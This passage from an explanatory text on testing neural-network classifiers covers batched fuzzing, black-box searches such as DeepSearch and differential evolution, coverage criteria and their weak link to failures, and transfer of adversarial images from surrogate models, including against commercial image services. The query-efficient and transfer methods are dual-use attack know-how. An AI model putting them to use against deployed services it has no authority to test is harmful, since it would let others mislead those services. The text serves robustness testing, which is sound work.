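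The comparison between seed rules is more useful, because all three had the same advantage. Networks retrained on failures found with TensorFuzz's rule lost an average of 21.05 points on the original test sets, and 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. Training on many variations of a few images seems to have made the networks worse on other images. Equalised sampling and DeepHunter's rule mostly avoided this loss. On held-out failures, equalised sampling gained 6.65 points more than DeepHunter's rule on CIFAR-100 but did slightly worse on SVHN.

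### Running many mutations at once

A GPU can run a batch of small images through a network in little more time than a single image takes, but most fuzzers for neural networks mutate and check one image per round. Zhang and Sui rewrote the whole loop to work on batches, including seed selection, mutation, the validity limit, the oracle and the coverage feedback. Each image in a batch comes from its own seed and keeps its own limits and correct label.

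They tested the method on three networks for traffic signs, two for CIFAR-100 and one for TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. For comparison, they wrote a version that handles one image at a time, based on DeepHunter's general design but not its code. Batching raised the speed from 15.2 to 524 mutated images per second on CIFAR-100 (about 34 times) and from 10.9 to 430.7 on TinyImageNet (about 40 times). On traffic signs, where each batch held only 14 or 15 images, the gain was about fivefold.

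Batching increased the number of failures found much less than it increased speed. The batched version found about four times as many failures as the sequential version on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, but only 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet (25,274 against 16,890). The batched version had 60 seconds per network, while the sequential version had 60 seconds per seed. Zhang and Sui also adjusted the size of each pixel's change to its permitted range, but this altered the number of failures by less than 10% in the main comparison.

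The totals count failing images, not separate weaknesses. The 25,274 failures on TinyImageNet came from 199 seeds, or about 127 per seed, and this fuzzer keeps returning to images that have already failed. The reported head start may also be too large. The sequential version's first failure appears after 60.1 to 60.2 seconds on all three collections, just after the first seed's 60 seconds ran out. This suggests that the program recorded failures only at the end of each seed's turn, although Zhang and Sui attribute the delay to the sequential version's low speed.

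The fuzzer gives half the weight to gradient-based methods when it selects mutations, which makes it white-box. Its noise mutations don't need gradients, so a tester who can run a model locally without seeing its internals could still gain speed from batches. Someone who pays a remote service for each query would save time at most, because every image still costs the same.

### Feedback from outputs

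Without access to a model's internals, a fuzzer has to judge a mutated image by the system's output. One option is to measure coverage of the model's co-domain, the set of outputs it could give. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) propose this for generating black-box tests in *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*. They argue that the usual coverage criteria measure each neuron or layer in isolation and miss their combined effect.

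A fuzzer can also ignore coverage and search for images that bring the system closer to a wrong answer. This search is more direct, but it can repeatedly find the same kind of failure. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) argue in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* that neither coverage guidance nor mutation of the whole image is good at finding varied failures close to the original data.

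### DeepSearch

DeepSearch, a black-box fuzzer by Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), in *DeepSearch*, uses the scores that a classifier returns for each class. It starts from a correctly labelled image and may change any pixel value by at most ε. The search tries to reduce the gap between the correct class and a rival:

g(x) = score of the correct class − score of the rival class

The label changes when the gap to any rival falls below zero. In each round, DeepSearch works on the rival with the smallest gap.

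The method relies on a property of linear functions, in which each input value adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. Within a box-shaped region, a linear function always has a lowest point at a corner, where every value is at its lower or upper limit. The tester can find that corner by trying each pixel value at both limits, keeping the limit that gives the smaller gap, and then applying all the choices together.

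Suppose an image has two pixels, the gap is 0.04, and each pixel may move by 0.03. Lowering the first pixel reduces the gap to 0.01, while raising it increases the gap to 0.07. Raising the second pixel reduces the gap to 0.025, while lowering it increases the gap to 0.055. Neither reduction alone changes the label, but together they lower the gap by 0.045, to −0.005, and the label changes.

A neural network is not linear, so changes that each help on their own may partly cancel when combined. DeepSearch treats the network as linear only inside the small region that ε allows. If the first corner does not change the label, the search starts again from there, and the same tests may give different limits for some pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that only reduces the score of the correct class, and used it against networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

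#### Fewer queries

Testing every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture separately would take at least 150,528 queries per pass. DeepSearch first groups neighbouring pixels into square blocks and changes each block's values together. With blocks of 32 by 32, the picture has 147 groups, counting each colour separately. If the search fails, DeepSearch splits every block into four and tries again.

DeepSearch also saves queries by starting with every pixel at its lower limit, so it only has to test the effect of raising each group, which takes one query per group. On SVHN, starting with 4-by-4 blocks instead of single pixels reduced the average for an ordinary network from 742 queries to 229. Grouping works because neighbouring pixels often have to change in the same direction to mislead the network.

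#### Refining a failure

After finding a failure, DeepSearch tries to make the change smaller by bisection. If an image fails with a limit of 8 steps on the usual scale of 255, the fuzzer shrinks the same pattern of changes to 4 steps. If the label is still wrong, it tries 2, and if the label is right again, it tries 6. It continues until it finds the smallest version of this pattern that still causes an error, to the desired precision.

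A different pattern might work with an even smaller change, so DeepSearch runs the original search again inside the reduced limit. If it finds another failure, it shrinks that one too. It stops when a new search finds nothing. On ImageNet, the average L∞ change was 1.50% of the image's largest pixel value, compared with 3.16% for the competitor with the closest success rate.

#### Success rates and queries

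Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSearch on 1,000 correctly labelled images each from ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8 steps out of 255. They allowed 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet and 20,000 on the other two. Some networks had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. In the table, the query averages cover only successful searches, and the competitor is Parsimonious, the strongest of the four other black-box methods tested.

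| Network under test | DeepSearch: success rate | DeepSearch: average queries | Parsimonious: success rate | Parsimonious: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | 100% | 229 | 100% | 337 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 100% | 247 | 100% | 339 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 561 | 98.3% | 660 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 83.1% | 1,808 | 78.9% | 2,174 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.7% | 963 | 47.4% | 1,228 |

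DeepSearch used fewer queries than Parsimonious on every network, but its success rate was sometimes only slightly higher. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the difference was three images in 1,000.

The average of 963 queries for that network also leaves out the unsuccessful searches. If each of those used its full 20,000 queries, the average over all 1,000 images was about 10,900. The figures exclude refinement too, because Zhang and colleagues stopped counting queries once they had a failure. A tester who wants the smallest possible changes will need more queries.

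A success rate near 100% means that almost every seed had at least one failing image within the limit, though most images within the limit may still be classified correctly. DeepSearch looks for the most harmful combination of changes, which random changes of the same size may almost never produce.

### Evolving the direction of change

In *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) also use output scores, but they search for the direction of change with an evolutionary algorithm instead of reading it from a gradient. They start with 100 random patterns, each of which assigns +1 (raise) or −1 (lower) to every pixel value.

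To make a new pattern, the algorithm picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

v = sign(a + (b − c))

The pattern v takes its value from a where b and c agree, because their difference there is zero, and from b where they differ. The algorithm then mixes v with an existing pattern, taking about 90% of the values from v. It applies the mixture and the existing pattern to the image separately and keeps the one that leaves the smaller gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

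After a set number of generations, the method changes the image slightly in the direction of the best pattern, then starts another round. During the search, it tests patterns using larger changes than it then makes to the image, because tiny changes may reveal too little about which direction to take. It also keeps the best 20% of the patterns for the next round. On ImageNet, the success rate was 98.6% with both features, 70.3% without the larger trial changes and zero without the reused patterns.

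Lin and colleagues counted an ImageNet test as a success only if the correct label dropped out of the classifier's top five predictions. By this standard, TensorFuzz succeeded on 31.1% of images and random testing on none. The comparison favours a method designed to find adversarial examples, whereas TensorFuzz searches for unfamiliar activations. However, the random testing result supports the point that failures can exist around nearly every seed and still be very hard to find by chance.

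This method seems to need many more queries than DeepSearch. On ImageNet, it took 861 iterations on average to produce the first successful image. If each iteration tested all 100 patterns, that is about 86,000 queries, compared with 561 for DeepSearch. The two studies used different networks, limits and definitions of success, so the ratio is only rough, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

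Lin and colleagues also tested a commercial image recognition service from Alibaba Cloud, which returned scores for at most five labels. With up to 5,000 queries per image, they changed the top label for 23 of 25 sampled images. They allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the limit used for DeepSearch. At the price they give, about $1.50 for 5,000 queries, the whole test would have cost at most $37.50. The sample is small, but the result shows that a tester can work with scores that are incomplete and are not probabilities.

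BET (black-box efficient testing) uses the sensitivity of convolutional networks to "continuous perturbations". *BET* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reports that retraining a network on the errors found raised its accuracy by up to 3%. That is far below the 77.53 points in FuzzInsight, as expected if BET's figure is for ordinary test images rather than images chosen because the network had failed on them.

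### When only the label comes back

When a system returns only a label, DeepSearch can't measure whether raising the values of a block of pixels has brought the image closer to an error, and the evolutionary method can't rank its patterns until one of them changes the label. The fuzzer then has no basis for choosing among mutated images that have not failed, so keeping them in a queue is much less useful.

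Bisection still works, because it only requires checking whether the label is right. With 100 levels of fog to add to a seed, a tester needs about seven queries to find a level where the label changes, provided the thickest fog causes an error. The method assumes the label changes only once. If the classifier fails at level 30, is correct at 40 and fails again at 70, bisection may find the failure at 70 and miss the earlier one. Checking a few lower levels afterwards reduces this risk.

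The result of such a search is a number, which can take the place of the missing score. Let θ be a direction of change with length 1, and let f(x) and y again be the returned label and the correct one. The distance to an error in that direction is

h(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ) ≠ y

Bisection estimates the distance h(θ) from labels alone. The tester can then alter θ slightly, measure the distance again and keep the new direction if the distance is shorter. Lin and colleagues mention a label-only method by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that treats the task as an optimisation problem in this way and also works on models other than neural networks, such as decision trees. Comparing two directions takes several queries, which helps explain why label-only methods can need tens of thousands.

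With a small budget, spreading a few realistic mutations over many seeds therefore makes more sense than searching for the smallest possible change to one. The tester can still use the results from some seeds to choose later tests. If light fog changes the classifier's label for most traffic signs with a white background, for example, the tester can concentrate on similar signs next.

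## What coverage measures and whether it predicts failures

Testers use coverage mainly to guide a fuzzer's search and to judge whether a test set is sufficient. A test manager might, for example, hold back a program until the tests have run 90% of its lines. To guide a search, coverage only has to lead to failures more often than chance would. A measure of sufficiency also needs a known maximum, and it should never fall when somebody adds a test. Testers also use coverage to choose which unlabelled inputs are worth labelling, according to Guo and colleagues' review of 89 papers on coverage for neural networks.

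### Neuron coverage and finer counts

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set T. With oₙ(x) for the output of neuron n on input x,

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with oₙ(x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and produces these outputs for three pictures of cats:

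| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, picture A activates neurons 1 and 3, and picture B activates neurons 1 and 4. A test set of A and B therefore covers three of the four neurons, or 75%. Picture C activates the same neurons as A, so a test set of B and C also covers 75%.

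Suppose that neuron 1 gives the score for "cat" and neuron 3 the score for "dog". The classifier labels A and B correctly but calls C a dog, because neuron 3 outputs 0.9 and neuron 1 only 0.6. The two test sets have equal coverage, yet only the one with C reveals a failure. Coverage doesn't distinguish them because it records only whether each neuron's output is above 0.5, while the error depends on how far above 0.5 each output is.

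The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, A and B still cover 75%, but B and C cover 100%. At 0.75, both sets cover 50%. Using 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit classifiers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as covered if its output is positive. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that with a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images can cover 100% of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. A fuzzer guided by that measure would then have no uncovered neurons to target.

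A finer measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's normal range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The normal range runs from the lowest to the highest output that the neuron produced on the training data.

KMNC(T) = (number of sections, over all neurons, that some x in T reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

If every neuron in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are 16 sections. A and B together reach seven of them, and so do B and C, so both sets score 43.75%. With enough sections, the sets would score differently, but tiny differences between nearly identical pictures would also count as new behaviour.

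Other criteria measure extreme neuron activity. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below a neuron's normal range, while strong-activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage compares a test input with the training data instead of counting neurons. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe two versions. Both start from α(x), the list of outputs that one chosen layer produces for input x. Likelihood surprise is high when such a list was rare in training:

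LSA(x) = −log p(α(x))

Here p is a density estimated from the training inputs that belong to the class the model predicts for x. Distance surprise uses two training inputs. The first, a, is the one closest to x in the predicted class, and the second, b, is the one closest to a in any other class:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

If x lies 3 units from a, and a lies 6 units from b, the surprise is 0.5. An input 9 units from a would score 1.5, meaning it is farther from its own class than a is from the neighbouring class.

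To turn surprise into coverage, the tester sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U, divides the range between them into n sections and computes

SC(T) = (number of sections that contain the surprise value of some x in T) / n

The upper limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a traffic-sign classifier. A test set scores well if its inputs have many different degrees of surprise. Ten extremely surprising pictures cover only one section if their values are nearly the same.

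All these measures need outputs from inside the network, and surprise coverage also needs the training data. They suit a grey-box tester at best.

### The argument for coverage

The argument that coverage predicts failures assumes that a higher score means the tests have exercised more varied behaviour. It also assumes that errors are tied to particular behaviours, so tests that exercise more behaviours expose more errors. If both assumptions hold, a test set with higher coverage should find more failures than one with lower coverage, even when the two are the same size.

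Both premises are well founded for ordinary software, where a mistake on line 40 can't cause a failure until some test runs that line. Neurons are different because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction, so "uncovered" doesn't mean "unused". Aghababaeyan and Bagherzadeh (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, add that adversarial inputs, which fail although their seeds pass, break the homogeneity assumption that inputs exercising the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together.

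An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives evidence against the first premise. They made 10,000 altered copies of 100 CIFAR-10 test images by adding faint random noise. They then measured how much this set and the set of 10,000 original test images each added to the coverage from the training data. On a ResNet, with 100 sections per neuron, the original images raised multisection coverage by 8.52 percentage points and the noisy copies raised it by 26.96. The noise apparently pushed many neurons' outputs into new sections, although the copies showed only 100 scenes. Coverage therefore increased with variation that most testers would consider trivial.

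*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies that tested whether coverage is related to failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that neuron coverage was neither positively nor strongly correlated with defect detection. It was no better as a guide to whether test images looked natural or whether the predicted labels were spread evenly over the classes. Li and colleagues found that coverage criteria did not effectively distinguish natural test sets of the same size with different error rates.

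### Correlations that change sign

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test that controlled for the number of inputs. Researchers had often compared a test set with a bigger one made by adding adversarial examples, and credited the increase in coverage to those examples. In a trial on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues started with 5,000 test images that reached a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%. Much of the earlier increase could therefore have come simply from having more inputs.

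The main study used nine pairs of models and datasets. For each pair and each method of generating adversarial inputs, there were 500 test sets of equal size, which mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. The measure was the Spearman correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if ranking the sets by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by share of adversarial inputs, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The experiments took more than six months of computing.

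The table gives selected results for sets of 1,000 inputs. For the six image classifiers, the researchers made adversarial images with the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses gradients to find small changes. For the steering network, they blocked out parts of the image or changed its lighting. For speech, they used gradients to alter recordings so that the recogniser returned a chosen text.

| Model and data | Change | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Strong-activation coverage | Likelihood surprise coverage |
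|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
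| Dave, driving scenes | Blocked parts | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave, driving scenes | Lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | Gradient-based | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Neuron coverage has a correlation of 0.25 for one ImageNet classifier and −0.26 for the other. The correlation for strong-activation coverage changes sign within a single network, from 0.53 when parts of the picture are blocked to −0.65 when the lighting changes. Multisection coverage has a negative correlation in 13 of the 29 combinations of model and attack, and a positive correlation of at least moderate strength in only one. A tester cannot know in advance which sign to expect for a new model.

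The correlation also depends on the attack. For ResNet-20, the correlation for strong-activation coverage was 0.14 with Carlini–Wagner but 0.72 with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the whole image in one step without trying to keep the change small. Larger changes push more neurons beyond their normal range. An experiment that used only the fast gradient sign method would have made this criterion look much better.

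Likelihood surprise did best, with at least a moderate positive correlation on five of the nine pairs. But it depends on an upper limit, U, that nobody knows how to choose. In the main study, Chen and colleagues set U to the highest surprise value among all the test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the top tenth of values, the correlation with Carlini–Wagner images fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on MNIST and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. This is probably because many adversarial images were in that top tenth, so lowering U to exclude irrelevant inputs also excluded failures.

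These correlations mostly show whether a criterion responds to adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues also built sets containing only ordinary inputs and compared coverage with the share of wrong outputs. They found no significant correlation in 73.77% of cases, a weak positive one in 21.31% and a negative one in 4.92%. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because random sets of ordinary inputs contain such similar numbers of errors that they would be hard to rank even with a good measure. For example, VGG-19 is right on 64.73% of ImageNet test images, so a random set of 1,000 will contain about 353 errors, give or take 15.

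Counting failures also ignores how varied they are, so low coverage could correctly reflect that a test set's failures are mostly versions of the same mistake. However, none of this supports the common use of high coverage to predict that a test set will reveal many failures.

### Measuring whole layers

Yuan and colleagues blame the poor results on the habit of treating each neuron separately and converting its output into "covered" or "not covered". They propose neural coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread and how they vary together:

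NLC(T) = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(oᵢ, oⱼ)|

The first sum runs over the layers, and mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l. The other two sums run over all pairs of neurons in that layer. The covariance, cov(oᵢ, oⱼ), is large and positive if two neurons tend to rise together over the test set, and large and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a neuron paired with itself, it is the variance, which measures how far the neuron's outputs spread around their average. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of sections.

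On the noise test, NLC ranked the image sets as Yuan and colleagues wanted for all six combinations of three networks and two image collections. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, NLC rose by 1.03 for the real test images, 0.47 for 100,000 noisy copies and 0.05 for 10,000 noisy copies.

They also used NLC to guide a fuzzer and compared it with random mutation. Vekariya and colleagues made no such comparison, and their criteria differed more in the computation they required than in effect. With NLC, 8,716 of 10,000 images produced for the CIFAR-10 ResNet caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 under random mutation. On ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. When guided by multisection coverage, the fuzzer kept no images in either case.

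The comparison with random mutation is uneven. The guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations before keeping an image, while the random one always kept its first attempt. Random mutation also skipped the validity check. That check was loose, since it accepted any image in which fewer than 20% of the pixels had changed or no pixel had changed by more than 102 of the 255 steps. As written, the algorithm compares each image with its immediate parent, so changes can add up over generations.

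An error rate of 99.75% on ImageNet is reason to suspect that many of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. Yuan and colleagues report that the NLC images scored best on two automatic measures of naturalness, but those measures compare general image statistics and don't check whether a picture of a hen still shows a hen. The experiment makes NLC a promising guide for test generation, but it doesn't establish how many of the errors were real failures.

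### Objections to the layer-wise measure

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion because adding tests can lower it. If a single neuron outputs 10 for one input and −10 for another, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and updated the score only when it increased, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the fuzzer sees 10 and −10 first, it ignores 5 and −5 and the score stays at 100. If it sees 5 and −5 first, the score starts at 25 and then rises to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores for each network. The gap ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. Differences of this size matter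 little for fuzzing, but they make it harder to compare two similar test sets.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to make the score as high as they can. Although the formula includes every layer, Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately, which would avoid the imbalance, but two test sets could then each score higher on some layers.

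Kim and colleagues also object that NLC can't distinguish between patterns of covariance that have the same sum. They give two covariance tables for three neurons that each have a variance of 4. In the first, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with both neuron 1 and neuron 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both tables. They suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread and is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and wouldn't solve the other problems.

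Kim and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is less decisive. Yuan and colleagues assumed that real images should score higher on coverage than noisy copies of 100 images, and that adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues reply that a network may treat a noisy copy as something new, and that a test set of only unusual cases can find many failures while covering little. The second point seems right. The first depends on the purpose of the test, since noisy copies of 100 images don't show how the network handles other scenes.

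Kim and colleagues also tested images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction. Yuan and colleagues had ranked 1,000 such images below the full test set. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network and counted how many each set detected. The ordinary test set detected 44 and the weakly changed images 46. The difference is small, and Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set instead of 1,000 images. Still, planting faults is a better way to compare test sets than assuming a ranking, because the tester can count how many faults each set detects.

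Xie and colleagues tried another way of linking coverage to a network's decisions. Their method works backwards from the winning score to identify the neurons in each layer that contributed most to it. These neurons form a path, and coverage measures how many different paths the tests follow. Blocking the outputs along the paths changed the predictions in 98.9% of cases on average, so the chosen neurons clearly mattered. One version of the measure could also distinguish between test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors. But finding the paths requires the network's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

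### Coverage that needs no internals

A black-box tester can measure the variety of the inputs instead. Aghababaeyan and Bagherzadeh's approach includes geometric diversity, which uses a separate network to describe each picture as a list of numbers, called features. The features form the rows of a table V, and the diversity of the test set is

GD(T) = det(V · Vᵀ)

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. For two pictures whose feature lists have length 1, the product is a 2 × 2 table with 1s on the diagonal and c, the cosine of the angle between the lists, in the other two places. Its determinant is 1 − c², so identical pictures score 0, similar pictures with a cosine of 0.9 score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and very different pictures with a cosine of 0.1 score 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

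Treated as vectors, the two lists form the sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is its squared area. With more pictures, it is a squared volume. A single exact duplicate makes the score zero, however varied the other pictures are. If all the vectors have length 1, adding a picture can never increase the score. The score is also always zero if there are more pictures than features. Geometric diversity therefore suits a tester who wants to choose, say, 100 varied pictures from 10,000, but it can't show whether 100 pictures are enough.

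The score is also the same for every system under test, because it depends only on the pictures and the separate network. If one classifier fails in fog and another fails at night, a varied set of daytime pictures gets the same high score for both, although it may reveal neither weakness. A more varied test set is more likely to include a difficult condition, but only if the separate network's features reflect that condition.

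Dola and colleagues measure coverage in the latent space of a generative model. Kim and colleagues describe the method, called input domain coverage. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each test picture into a short latent vector and then rebuilds the picture from it. The tester then counts how many combinations of latent values the test set contains.

Suppose the vector has eight numbers and the tester divides each into five ranges. There are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations of all eight, far too many to cover, so combinatorial testing usually covers small groups of numbers instead. Eight numbers make 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 700. One picture covers 28 of these, so at least 25 pictures are needed to cover them all. The score has a definite maximum, and adding a picture can never reduce it.

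Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between input domain coverage and fault detection, and say it complements neuron-based measures. That makes it more promising than neuron coverage for an outside tester. However, the result depends on the autoencoder. If two latent values never occur together in a real picture, the tester can reach 100% only with invalid images. If the autoencoder has never learned to represent raindrops on a lens, a test set with full coverage may contain no pictures of them.

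### What coverage could mean for speech

For recordings, a tester can define coverage in terms that people understand. English has about 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. With six accents and four noise conditions, there are 40 × 6 × 4 = 960 combinations, and coverage is the share of these that occur in at least one recording. A sentence with 20 different phonemes, spoken in one accent and one kind of noise, covers 20 combinations. With such sentences, the tester needs at least 48 recordings, two for each combination of accent and noise.

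The main advantage of this kind of coverage is that testers can use a gap to decide what to record next. If the test set has no Scottish speakers in traffic noise, they can record some, whereas knowing that a particular neuron is uncovered doesn't help them choose a recording. ASDF, a tool that tests recognisers on synthetic speech, also analyses phonemes, which could help testers decide where to add recordings.

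Even full coverage of the 960 combinations would be a low standard, because it would leave out speaking speed, unusual names and the effect of one sound on the next. Counting pairs of neighbouring phonemes would capture some of that effect, but would raise the number of possible sound units from 40 to as many as 1,600. The choice of categories also matters, since a single label such as "Scottish" covers speakers from Glasgow and Shetland, who sound quite different.

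Coverage measures based on a recogniser's internal activations have a mixed record. In the study by Chen and colleagues, test sets with more adversarial recordings had lower neuron coverage (a correlation of −0.79) and lower top-k coverage (−0.96), but their likelihood surprise coverage was higher (0.80). The model was a version of DeepSpeech that recognised single words in one-second recordings, so the same pattern may not hold for a system that transcribes whole conversations.

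DeepCruiser (2018) uses coverage criteria designed for recurrent recognisers. A recurrent network processes sound in short slices and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each slice to the next. State-based coverage groups similar states into regions and counts the regions that a test set visits, and can also count the moves between them. If one recording takes the network through regions 1, 2 and 3, and a second takes it through 1, 3 and 2, the second visits no new regions but makes new moves, so it adds coverage only if the tester counts moves.

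Whisper doesn't have a recurrent state of this kind, so these criteria don't apply to it directly. A tester with access to the model could try them on the internal values at each step of its decoder. A customer of a commercial transcription service has no access to such values and can only measure coverage over the recordings or the transcripts.

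## Adversarial images made on one model to test another

A customer who gets only labels from an image classification service can still search for adversarial images using gradients computed on a surrogate model. Only the finished image goes to the system under test, so each test uses one query, however long the search took. The method works only if the perturbation transfers from the surrogate to that system.

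### Why perturbations transfer

The earliest evidence of transfer came from small images of handwritten digits, which Szegedy and colleagues used to examine it in 2013, according to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that an adversarial perturbation lines up with the model's weights. If so, models that learn similar weights would share a weakness.

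Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs that five convolutional networks all labelled correctly. They perturbed each photograph to fool one network and then gave it to the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, between 61% and 95% of the perturbed photographs also fooled the second network. Random noise fooled the networks much less often. A shared design didn't clearly help, since photographs made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time and those made on ResNet-152, which is closely related to ResNet-50, fooled it 82% of the time.

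However, the gradients of every pair of networks were nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to zero, so Goodfellow's explanation did not fit these networks. Liu and colleagues then moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the region in which each network still gave the right label. The edges of these regions lay close together for all five networks, and the regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

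Nearly perpendicular gradients can still allow transfer if the perturbation is large. Suppose the cosine is 0.05, compared with a typical value of about 0.003 for two random directions in a picture with 150,528 values. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 24.3. This moves the picture about 24.3 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2 along the second network's gradient, which may be enough to change its label. A perturbation with a norm of 1 would move it only 0.05.

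This rough calculation agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that very small perturbations fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. Their map for VGG-16 also had a small area of wrong labels inside the region of correct ones. The other networks had no such area, so an image that lands in it fools only VGG-16. The images that transferred well had a root mean square change of about 23 steps out of 255. Changes of that size are probably visible, so the high success rates are a poor guide to how well faint perturbations transfer.

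Targeted perturbations made on a single surrogate almost never transferred to a second network, which returned the chosen label for at most 4% of the pictures. Farther from the original photograph, the networks give different wrong labels to the same image. In the plane of images that Liu and colleagues mapped, no network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels, so most labels a tester might choose did not occur there.

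### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one, such as the hole in VGG-16's map. They combined the networks' probabilities into a weighted average,

p(x) = Σₖ αₖ · pₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) holds the probabilities from network k and the weights αₖ add up to one. They then searched for a change that lowered the average for the correct label or raised it for a chosen one.

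Each trial used four of the five networks as surrogates and tested the pictures on the fifth. Untargeted pictures fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than before (17 to 18 steps on average). Targeted pictures produced the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, but with larger changes, of about 30 steps.

Liu and colleagues also sent pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted pictures made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph. Of those made on four networks, 76% received unrelated labels and 18% received a label close to the target. One picture showed rose hips, altered so that the surrogate models would classify it as a stupa, and Clarifai labelled it "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The percentages are approximate because Liu and colleagues judged the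 labels themselves, but they are good evidence that transfer is not limited to research models.

### Momentum

Searching longer on the surrogate can make a perturbation less effective against another model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, with a version that takes several small ones. The small steps raised the success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, from 72.3% to 100%, but lowered it on a related network, Inception-v4, from 28.2% to 22.8%.

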